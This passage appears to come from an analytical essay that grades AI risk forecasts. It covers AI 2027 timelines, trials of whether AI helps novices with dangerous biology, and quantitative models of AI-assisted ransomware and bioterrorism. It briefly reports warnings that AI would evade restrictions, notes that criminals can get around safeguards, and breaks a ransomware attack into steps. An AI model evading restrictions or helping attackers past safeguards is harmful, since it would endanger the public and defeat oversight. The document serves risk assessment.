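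By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the estimated pace higher, at 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and they used roughly 75% to project future dates. Some of the increase since February may not reflect faster progress, because they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the scenario's poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also reported that some predictions had clearly missed. The public was paying much less attention to AI than predicted in the scenario, by the survey measure they chose, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

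The forecasting company FutureSearch offers a partial outside check, since its staff contributed to the timeline forecasts behind AI 2027 but were the most conservative of the contributors. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) found what it called an unnerving number of parallels with real events. For example, an Anthropic model had become a powerful hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to it. China was notably absent from the parallels. FutureSearch moved its own forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. It also cautioned that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true, which makes a list of parallels weaker evidence than a comparison of numbers.

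The evidence changed again in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

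Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

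Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In addition, the five-month lead is for only one quantity, while the earlier gradings covered many.

Kokotajlo's dates show how unstable forecasts of timing can be. He tracks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In January 2026 his median was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. He had good reason to revise it as evidence arrived, but a forecast that moved about two years in seven months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the date being right.

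All these grades concern how fast AI progresses and how companies and governments behave. AI 2027 could be right about both and still be wrong that superintelligent AI would kill anyone.

### Reassurances that failed

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a model trained only on text would never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

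The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof solving one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, roughly 28 years before the median date. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such rapid progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

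Todd argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the following 18 months, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

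Nearly all of these errors are about what AI would be able to do. Reassurances about harm have held up better, as the elections and the job market show. The failed predictions about mathematics don't mean that sceptics must also be wrong about catastrophe, which is a different kind of claim. But the errors do weaken the common reassurance that dangerous abilities are too far off to matter.

### When a warning changes the outcome

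A warning can look foolish because people acted on it. The standard example is the year-2000 bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

On its own, a quiet day like that is almost no evidence that the warning was false. Suppose you think a warning has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, repairs have a 90% chance of preventing the disaster. A quiet day is then 90% likely if the warning is true and certain if it is false, so seeing one should lower your probability that the warning was true only from 50% to about 47%.

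Places that did not prepare provide much stronger evidence. If a correct warning meant an 80% chance of serious trouble in an unprepared country, a quiet day there should lower the same 50% confidence in the warning to about 17%. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, and they had few serious failures. But they depended less on computers, and they were not entirely unprepared because they could use fixes that software suppliers had already developed.

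Looking for the hazard directly also helps test a warning. Y2K repair teams found real faults when they set test computers' clocks forward, and some of the faults they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome risk results. The repairs prevented many failures, but less prepared countries also avoided widespread breakdowns, which suggests that predictions of general collapse were exaggerated.

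In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could download the replica. No wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's delay probably prevented very little misuse.

Prevention explains the elections somewhat better, but still not well. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited phone calls in February 2024, and large technology companies promised to detect and label fakes. But these measures did not cover freely downloadable software, or fakes made without AI that could have done much the same damage.

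For warnings about future AI, there may be no comparison case where people failed to prepare. Lifland and his colleagues deal with this by making their forecasts conditional on nobody slowing AI down. This is clearer than an unconditional date, but if companies or governments do slow it down, nobody will be able to grade the forecasts. People who issue warnings could make them easier to check later by naming faults that testers should find before any disaster. If testers look hard and never find those faults, the people who predicted them can't explain the result by saying that the disaster was prevented.

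### Kind, timing and scale

| Warning | Kind of problem | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of text generators (2019) | Right | Years too early | Little known damage |
| AI fakes in elections (2024) | Right | Right | Much too high |
| AI replaces radiologists (2016) | Right about scans, wrong about jobs | Too early | Much too high |
| Half of entry-level office jobs disappear (2025) | Undecided | Open until 2030 | Undecided |
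| AI seeks resources and evades restrictions (2006–2014) | Partly right | No firm date | Takeover has not happened |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Mostly right about abilities | Somewhat early, perhaps now late in one respect | Undecided |

Warnings have been most accurate about the kinds of problems AI would cause, partly because these are the easiest to predict correctly. A prediction that AI will someday evade restrictions, for example, has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong. Harms have tended to arrive later than warners expected, but abilities have often arrived sooner than most experts expected, so the dates in warnings aren't necessarily too early.

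The warnings in the table have been least accurate about scale, and none has yet been followed by damage as large as it described. That is a reason to discount the numbers in new warnings about smaller disasters. It is much weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

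## Trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

The warning that AI will help unskilled people make biological weapons has been tested more directly than any other warning about AI catastrophe. Checking a warning about AI usually means waiting for the predicted date, but researchers can test one step of this one now. They can give some novices AI and others only the internet, set both groups safe versions of the laboratory work, and compare the results. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources.

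### A forecast tied to a written test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of one in 2028.

They also asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments.

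Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

This doesn't mean that experts now put the risk at 1.5%, because the question asked them to imagine AI progress years ahead of their expectations. They may also have imagined AI that was years ahead at guiding a beginner through an experiment, and passing the test did not show that AI could do this.

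The numbers are also rough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That is slightly less than the figure for passing a written test, although making a virus is a much bigger step towards an epidemic. The experts thought the risk would fall back down to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

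### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A high score reflects an AI's knowledge. The forecast depended on that knowledge helping people do things, and in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether it did.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. The first group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where staff told them what to achieve but not how.

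The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who graded the samples did not know which group each one came from. Before the trial began, the researchers had registered their main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

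| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main measure, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

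So few people completed all three tasks that the AI group's lower completion rate is compatible with a modest benefit from AI on each task. If AI raised the chance of completing all three from 6.6% to 9.3%, a 1.42-fold improvement, we would expect about seven of the 77 people in that group to succeed. There would still be about a one-in-seven chance that four or fewer did.

The task results show where the reversal came from. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus, and five of them also completed the other core tasks. In the AI group, about 14 produced it, but only four of them completed the rest, because fewer happened to have also assembled the DNA.

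The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that gap. With the rates they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These gains could matter to someone with more than eight weeks, but the results for the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because the same people took the steps one after another.

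### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect in a study with no lab work. Novices attempted eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long coding task each. The 4.16 gain is also atypical, since the paper describes a roughly fourfold rise on one set of questions as its most extreme case.

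Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the virology test on which the 1.5% forecast depended. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models 55% to 61% by themselves, so the novices would have scored higher by letting the AI answer.

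This helps explain why the laboratory results differed. Someone can get full marks on a written test by copying a correct answer from an AI, but in a laboratory they still have to carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The trial's results give mixed support to the obvious explanation, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. But growing cells was the easiest core task, even though experts had expected it to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

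### Wrong advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a further explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials. That step needs no manual skill, so AI should have been able to help with it if it could help with anything.

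The original analysis suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. However, many of the 56 had also ordered wrong items. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

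If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 were probably more careful or able than those who didn't.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Novices were poorly equipped to spot these errors. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

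Better models can correct failures caused by poor advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, but not those caused by poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and cope better with badly written questions. SecureBio has a stake in this finding, because it wrote the virology test whose practical relevance the trial questioned. But *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND analysis of test scores, points the same way. It found that many biology questions have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

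Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would be the best way to find out how much this matters. Nobody seems to have published a repeat, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing it as a task for future studies. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that were more than a year old by then.

Luca Righetti, who co-wrote both the 2025 forecast and the paper on the trial, wrote in an essay for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new leading models while it was running. He thought the shortage of people able to run such trials was a bigger obstacle than the money, and proposed holding one every six months.

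### How the result changed forecasts

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. These forecasts were about twice the internet group's actual rate and five times the AI group's.

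Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%, although the groups were so small that chance may have affected the ranking. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how often novices would succeed. Their prediction that AI would raise the success rate by a third was closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the superforecasters' prediction that it would double.

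The survey also asked about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

It would be wrong to describe this as a fall from 1.5% to 0.2%. AI had reached the virologists' level on the written test before this survey began, yet the median forecaster started at 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier study. The two studies differed in several ways:

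| | Williams and colleagues | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | 47 experts and 30 superforecasters |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Starting risk | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Risk on an assumption | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a written test | 0.7% if a later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without |

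The second definition is broader, since an outbreak could meet it through economic damage alone, so the second panel's figure should have been higher, if anything. Perhaps its members were less worried people, or did not know about the test result. They may also have known about it and thought it less important than the first panel had expected. That would be a problem for conditional forecasts in general, because it would mean that people are poor at predicting how news will change their minds.

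The drop to 0.2% was also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so the narrowing can't all be attributed to the trial's result.

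A trial with novices also shouldn't have changed the number much, because Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, and an accident in a professional laboratory doesn't depend on what beginners can do.

For a repeat of the trial, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. They had expected too much of AI in the first trial and may have overcorrected. If the analysis of the notebooks is right, better advice on a single decision could raise the completion rate noticeably.

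### Experts, materials and motive

The trial's participants were beginners, but someone with training may get more out of the same AI. A trained biologist can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, which the novices had trouble doing. Trained biologists also start much closer to being able to do harm. No laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's has tested them. In the essay for METR, Righetti called for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, but warned that they would be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when it follows an established procedure.

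The work in the trial was easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and let people do them separately instead of as one continuous project. The virus was simpler to make than influenza. Nobody had to obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce it in quantity or spread it. The share of novices who completed the core tasks therefore doesn't measure how many could carry out an attack.

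Other features of the trial made the work harder for participants. They could not ask other people for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The trial did not include specialised biology tools, which Hong and colleagues say make fewer errors. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

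Safeguards also complicate the comparison. The laboratory trial's models had no safety classifiers, so they may have given out more information than the public versions do. But in the computer-based study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The trial also bears on the dispute between Amodei and Steph Batalis over whether a lack of skill or a lack of motive has kept biological attacks rare. Five beginners completed all three core tasks using only the internet. The tasks are therefore hard for novices but possible, which suggests that skill at this stage isn't the only thing preventing attacks. The remaining obstacles could be the materials, the later steps or a lack of motive, and a trial of paid volunteers can't show which of these matter. Converting uplift into expected deaths requires an estimate for each.

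## Models that turn test results into estimates of harm

Scores on other AI tests are as far from an estimate of harm as the results of the novice trials are. An AI that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles is clearly skilled, but the damage it could help cause also depends on how many criminals use it, how well their victims have protected themselves and how much a break-in costs.

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on test scores, requiring the company to add safeguards when an AI reaches a stated level of ability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that such policies limit ability without measuring risk, so nobody can say how much risk remains. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biology, but it too recommended studying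 the whole chain of events that leads to a harmful release.

### From a scenario to a distribution

Murray and his colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI propose a six-step method. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), they apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including a ransomware attack on a smaller company.

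The modellers first combined lists of attackers, targets and methods into hundreds of possible scenarios, then kept ones that were common in the past, realistic and likely to change with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software. The gang steals data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000. It is an "affiliate" of a larger criminal group, from which it rents its ransomware.

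Next, they calculate yearly harm as the number of gangs, times the attempts each gang makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. They then divide each attempt into steps, all of which the gang must complete to succeed. Finer steps are easier to match with a test, but they make it easier to overlook another route, as with Carlsmith's multiplication.

The modellers then estimate each part for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. In this table, the low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles:

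| Input without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
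| Staying in contact with hijacked machines | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the originals | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would succeed about 128 times, and about 38 victims would pay.

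To link these figures to AI, the modellers use two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench consists of competition puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they ask experts how likely a gang is to get in using an AI that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.

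The modellers combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it influences. Each box contains the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the boxes that point to it. In the ransomware network, the boxes at the top represent the hardest task an AI can solve on each test. Changing one of them changes the estimates for every attack step it points to, which changes the total. The network can also represent alternative methods. If a gang can try two independent methods with a 50% and a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6).

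Finally, a computer runs a simulation like the one Bates used for existential risk, drawing a value for each input from the range an expert gave. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, which avoids Bates's artificial mixtures of optimists and pessimists. Many runs produce a distribution of expected yearly harm. A modeller can then say, for example, that there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. This describes uncertainty about the long-run average, and actual damage could vary much more from year to year.

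### From no AI to AI that solves the hardest tasks

The cybersecurity paper uses "current AI" to mean the best systems of October 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the ransomware scenario, experts thought a gang's chance of getting in would stay near 60% with an AI that could solve only the easier tasks. It might rise close to 100% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks, because those involve exploiting the same sort of flaws that the gang would exploit. If nothing else changed, that rise would increase the chance of technical success from 6.4% to 10.7%, and the number of successful attacks from 128 to 213 a year.

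Even an AI that made all nine technical steps certain to succeed could multiply the number of successful attacks by at most 16, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage per attack have no such limit, and the experts disagreed most about these. Some expected AI to automate the slowest technical work, so that gangs could attack more often. Others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention from the police. One barrier that AI can't remove is the deposit of one bitcoin that LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked new affiliates to pay.

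If AI made entry certain and also doubled both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, there would be about 850 successful attacks a year. The doublings are only illustrative, but they show how quickly moderate changes multiply.

Across the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with current AI than without it in seven, and rose significantly further for AI that could solve the hardest tasks. In the other two, current AI appeared to reduce risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of working with unreliable tools and partly to the way the estimates were combined. For example, if the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the modellers' formula, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, gives an average of 13.5. If the estimate with AI is also most likely 10 but ranges only from 5 to 15, the average is 10. Risk then appears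 to fall by about a quarter, although the most likely number of gangs is the same.

### Data and judgement in the ransomware model

Many of the baseline inputs combine data with judgement. To estimate the number of gangs, the modellers started from a report that LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak and estimated that there were 700 affiliates in total. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size. Of that 40%, another 40% would both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those would enter through unpatched software, which left about ten gangs. The 29% comes from a survey of victims, but the modellers chose the share of ten-person gangs themselves.

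The figure of 200 attempts a year is also a compromise between estimates. One, based on how much work a gang can do, was 150. Another, based on how many attempts a gang might need to keep its members motivated, was 400. A third, based on records of past attacks and three or four successes per person, was 350. But some of those records count successes per affiliate rather than per person. LockBit's 2,500 victims over four years come to about three a year per affiliate, and the modellers elsewhere treat a whole gang as one affiliate. If that rate applies to the gang, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts instead of 350. The finished model implies 13 successful attacks a year per gang, roughly four times LockBit's rate per affiliate.

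The estimates of AI's effect are almost entirely judgement. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only the ransomware scenario described here. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. When the simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates produced increases in total risk that were in some cases more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts' estimates. If the simulated experts are equally conservative elsewhere, the estimates for the other eight scenarios understate the risk.

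Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities to test whether a reviewer would notice. He objected to all three, but he knew that some figures might be false, and his objections were mild. They had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. This kind of review can catch a large error, but it can't show whether 50% or 60% is right.

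### An epidemic expressed as expected deaths

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has done a similar conversion for biology. The online summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a lone attacker has a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic in any given year. The chance rises to 0.6% if AI does well in a test of attack planning and enables ten more out of every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Active Site's trial found no such gain in mid-2025, even with a simpler virus.

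The summary equates this rise with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The rise is half a percentage point, so an epidemic would have to kill about two million people on average (10,000 / 0.005). The 10,000 figure is an average over many years, and in more than 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic.

The result depends heavily on each input. This table changes one at a time by a factor of ten:

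| Change | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| Ten times as many people try | 1% | 6% | 100,000 |
| A released virus is a tenth as likely to spread | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1,000 |
| An epidemic kills 200,000 people | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1,000 |
| AI adds a tenth as much risk | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1,000 |

We can't tell from history which row is right. Suppose lone attackers have had the technical means for 25 years and none has caused an epidemic. That record would be 98% likely if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and 78% likely if it were 1%. It would be very unlikely only if the risk were above about 11% a year.

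Righetti's (2025) own estimates in the full report are somewhat higher. He puts the yearly risk at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it, and expected deaths at 2,000 and 14,000. The lower estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% match the median answers of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work. Their agreement provides some reassurance, but less than 11 independent estimates would, because they had seen his analysis.

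Righetti also rates the evidence for each input. He considers it good for the number of people with relevant degrees and for the deaths an epidemic might cause, which he estimates from natural pandemics. He considers it weak for how many people could succeed in a laboratory, how many would try, and how likely a released virus is to spread. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly reports experts' concern that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set.

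In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of people able to carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. Risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the additional people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology and he judges them less likely to try. He still assumes that AI would double the share of these people who try. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be lower, but by less than half.

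His 90% range for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The central figure of 14,000 is the median. Because the distribution is so lopsided, the mean is much higher, at about 60,000 if the distribution is roughly lognormal (meaning that the logarithms of its values follow a bell curve). The mean is more relevant for a government comparing the expected harm from this danger with that from others.

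### Missing scenarios, changing defences and outdated tests

Righetti's model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, so he describes it as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. Other models can also leave out routes to harm. Engineers can allow for this in a Bayesian network by adding a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this matters but set the term to zero for simplicity. They also favour attacks that resemble past ones, and argue that entirely new kinds will probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for ransomware, but it is a poor defence of any model of extinction, because extinction has no past cases.

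*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes filling this gap by pairing imagined scenarios with insurance methods. One group writes detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, including what might cause or prevent them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each disaster would happen and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine these estimates into a distribution of losses. For example, a disaster expected once in 1,000 years that would cost $50 billion adds $50 million a year to expected losses.

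The paper recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent. That is sensible, because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are likely to find it plausible. AI Impacts' respondents similarly gave higher estimates when the question mentioned a cause. But underwriters have no claims records for an unprecedented disaster, so the method improves the list of scenarios more than it improves the probabilities.

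Defenders can also make a model obsolete. The ransomware model assumes that gangs have unrestricted access to AI and that their victims do nothing new in response. Murray and colleagues think that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that criminals can already get around most safeguards. They say later versions could include defences and safeguards. Criminals' circumstances change too. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and the group has been much less important since.

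The tests go out of date even sooner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and the best score by the end of that year was 82%. Once AI can solve the hardest task in the risk model, further progress no longer changes the estimate. The modellers can substitute a harder test, but experts then have to estimate its effects from scratch.

Converting a score into the model's scale can also be crude. An OpenAI system solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The modellers added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, they could include without the sum of the ranks exceeding 113. The result was 14, so the model treats a system that solved five tasks, three of them fairly hard, as one that can solve the 14 easiest.

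All this makes precise results misleading, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They defend publishing the numbers because experts can then see where they disagree, and because a number can be shown to be wrong. For example, if a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses barely change, the model needs correcting.

### How nuclear engineers corrected their models

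Nuclear engineers have used models of this kind for half a century. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, combined failure rates for valves, pumps and other parts into an estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review in 1978 found the approach sound but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

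In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there noticed in time, which made it a near miss, an incident that did little damage but could have done much more in slightly different circumstances.

The Commission then began searching operating records for near misses and calculating how close each had come to a meltdown. Its first results, in 1982, implied that the risk in the 1970s had been at least 30 times the 1975 estimate, though the industry thought this far too high. The world's commercial reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five large ones have had severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 years of operation.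 Because reactor designs differ, this rate doesn't directly test the American study, but the original figure was probably too optimistic for reactors in general.

The closest equivalent to component data for AI would be repeated trials of individual steps, for example to measure how often people with AI complete a laboratory task or break into a test network. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials before the trials take place. One of their models also predicts more ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve BountyBench's hardest tasks, and they expect that security companies would notice the increase. Attributing it to AI would be difficult, because criminals' methods and the AI systems available to them are changing at the same time.

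Cyberattacks happen often enough for this kind of correction to work within a few years. For engineered epidemics, researchers may have only trials and near misses to learn from, and trials cover only some of the steps. Companies may also replace an AI system before a trial of it has finished, whereas a valve's failure rate stays useful for years.

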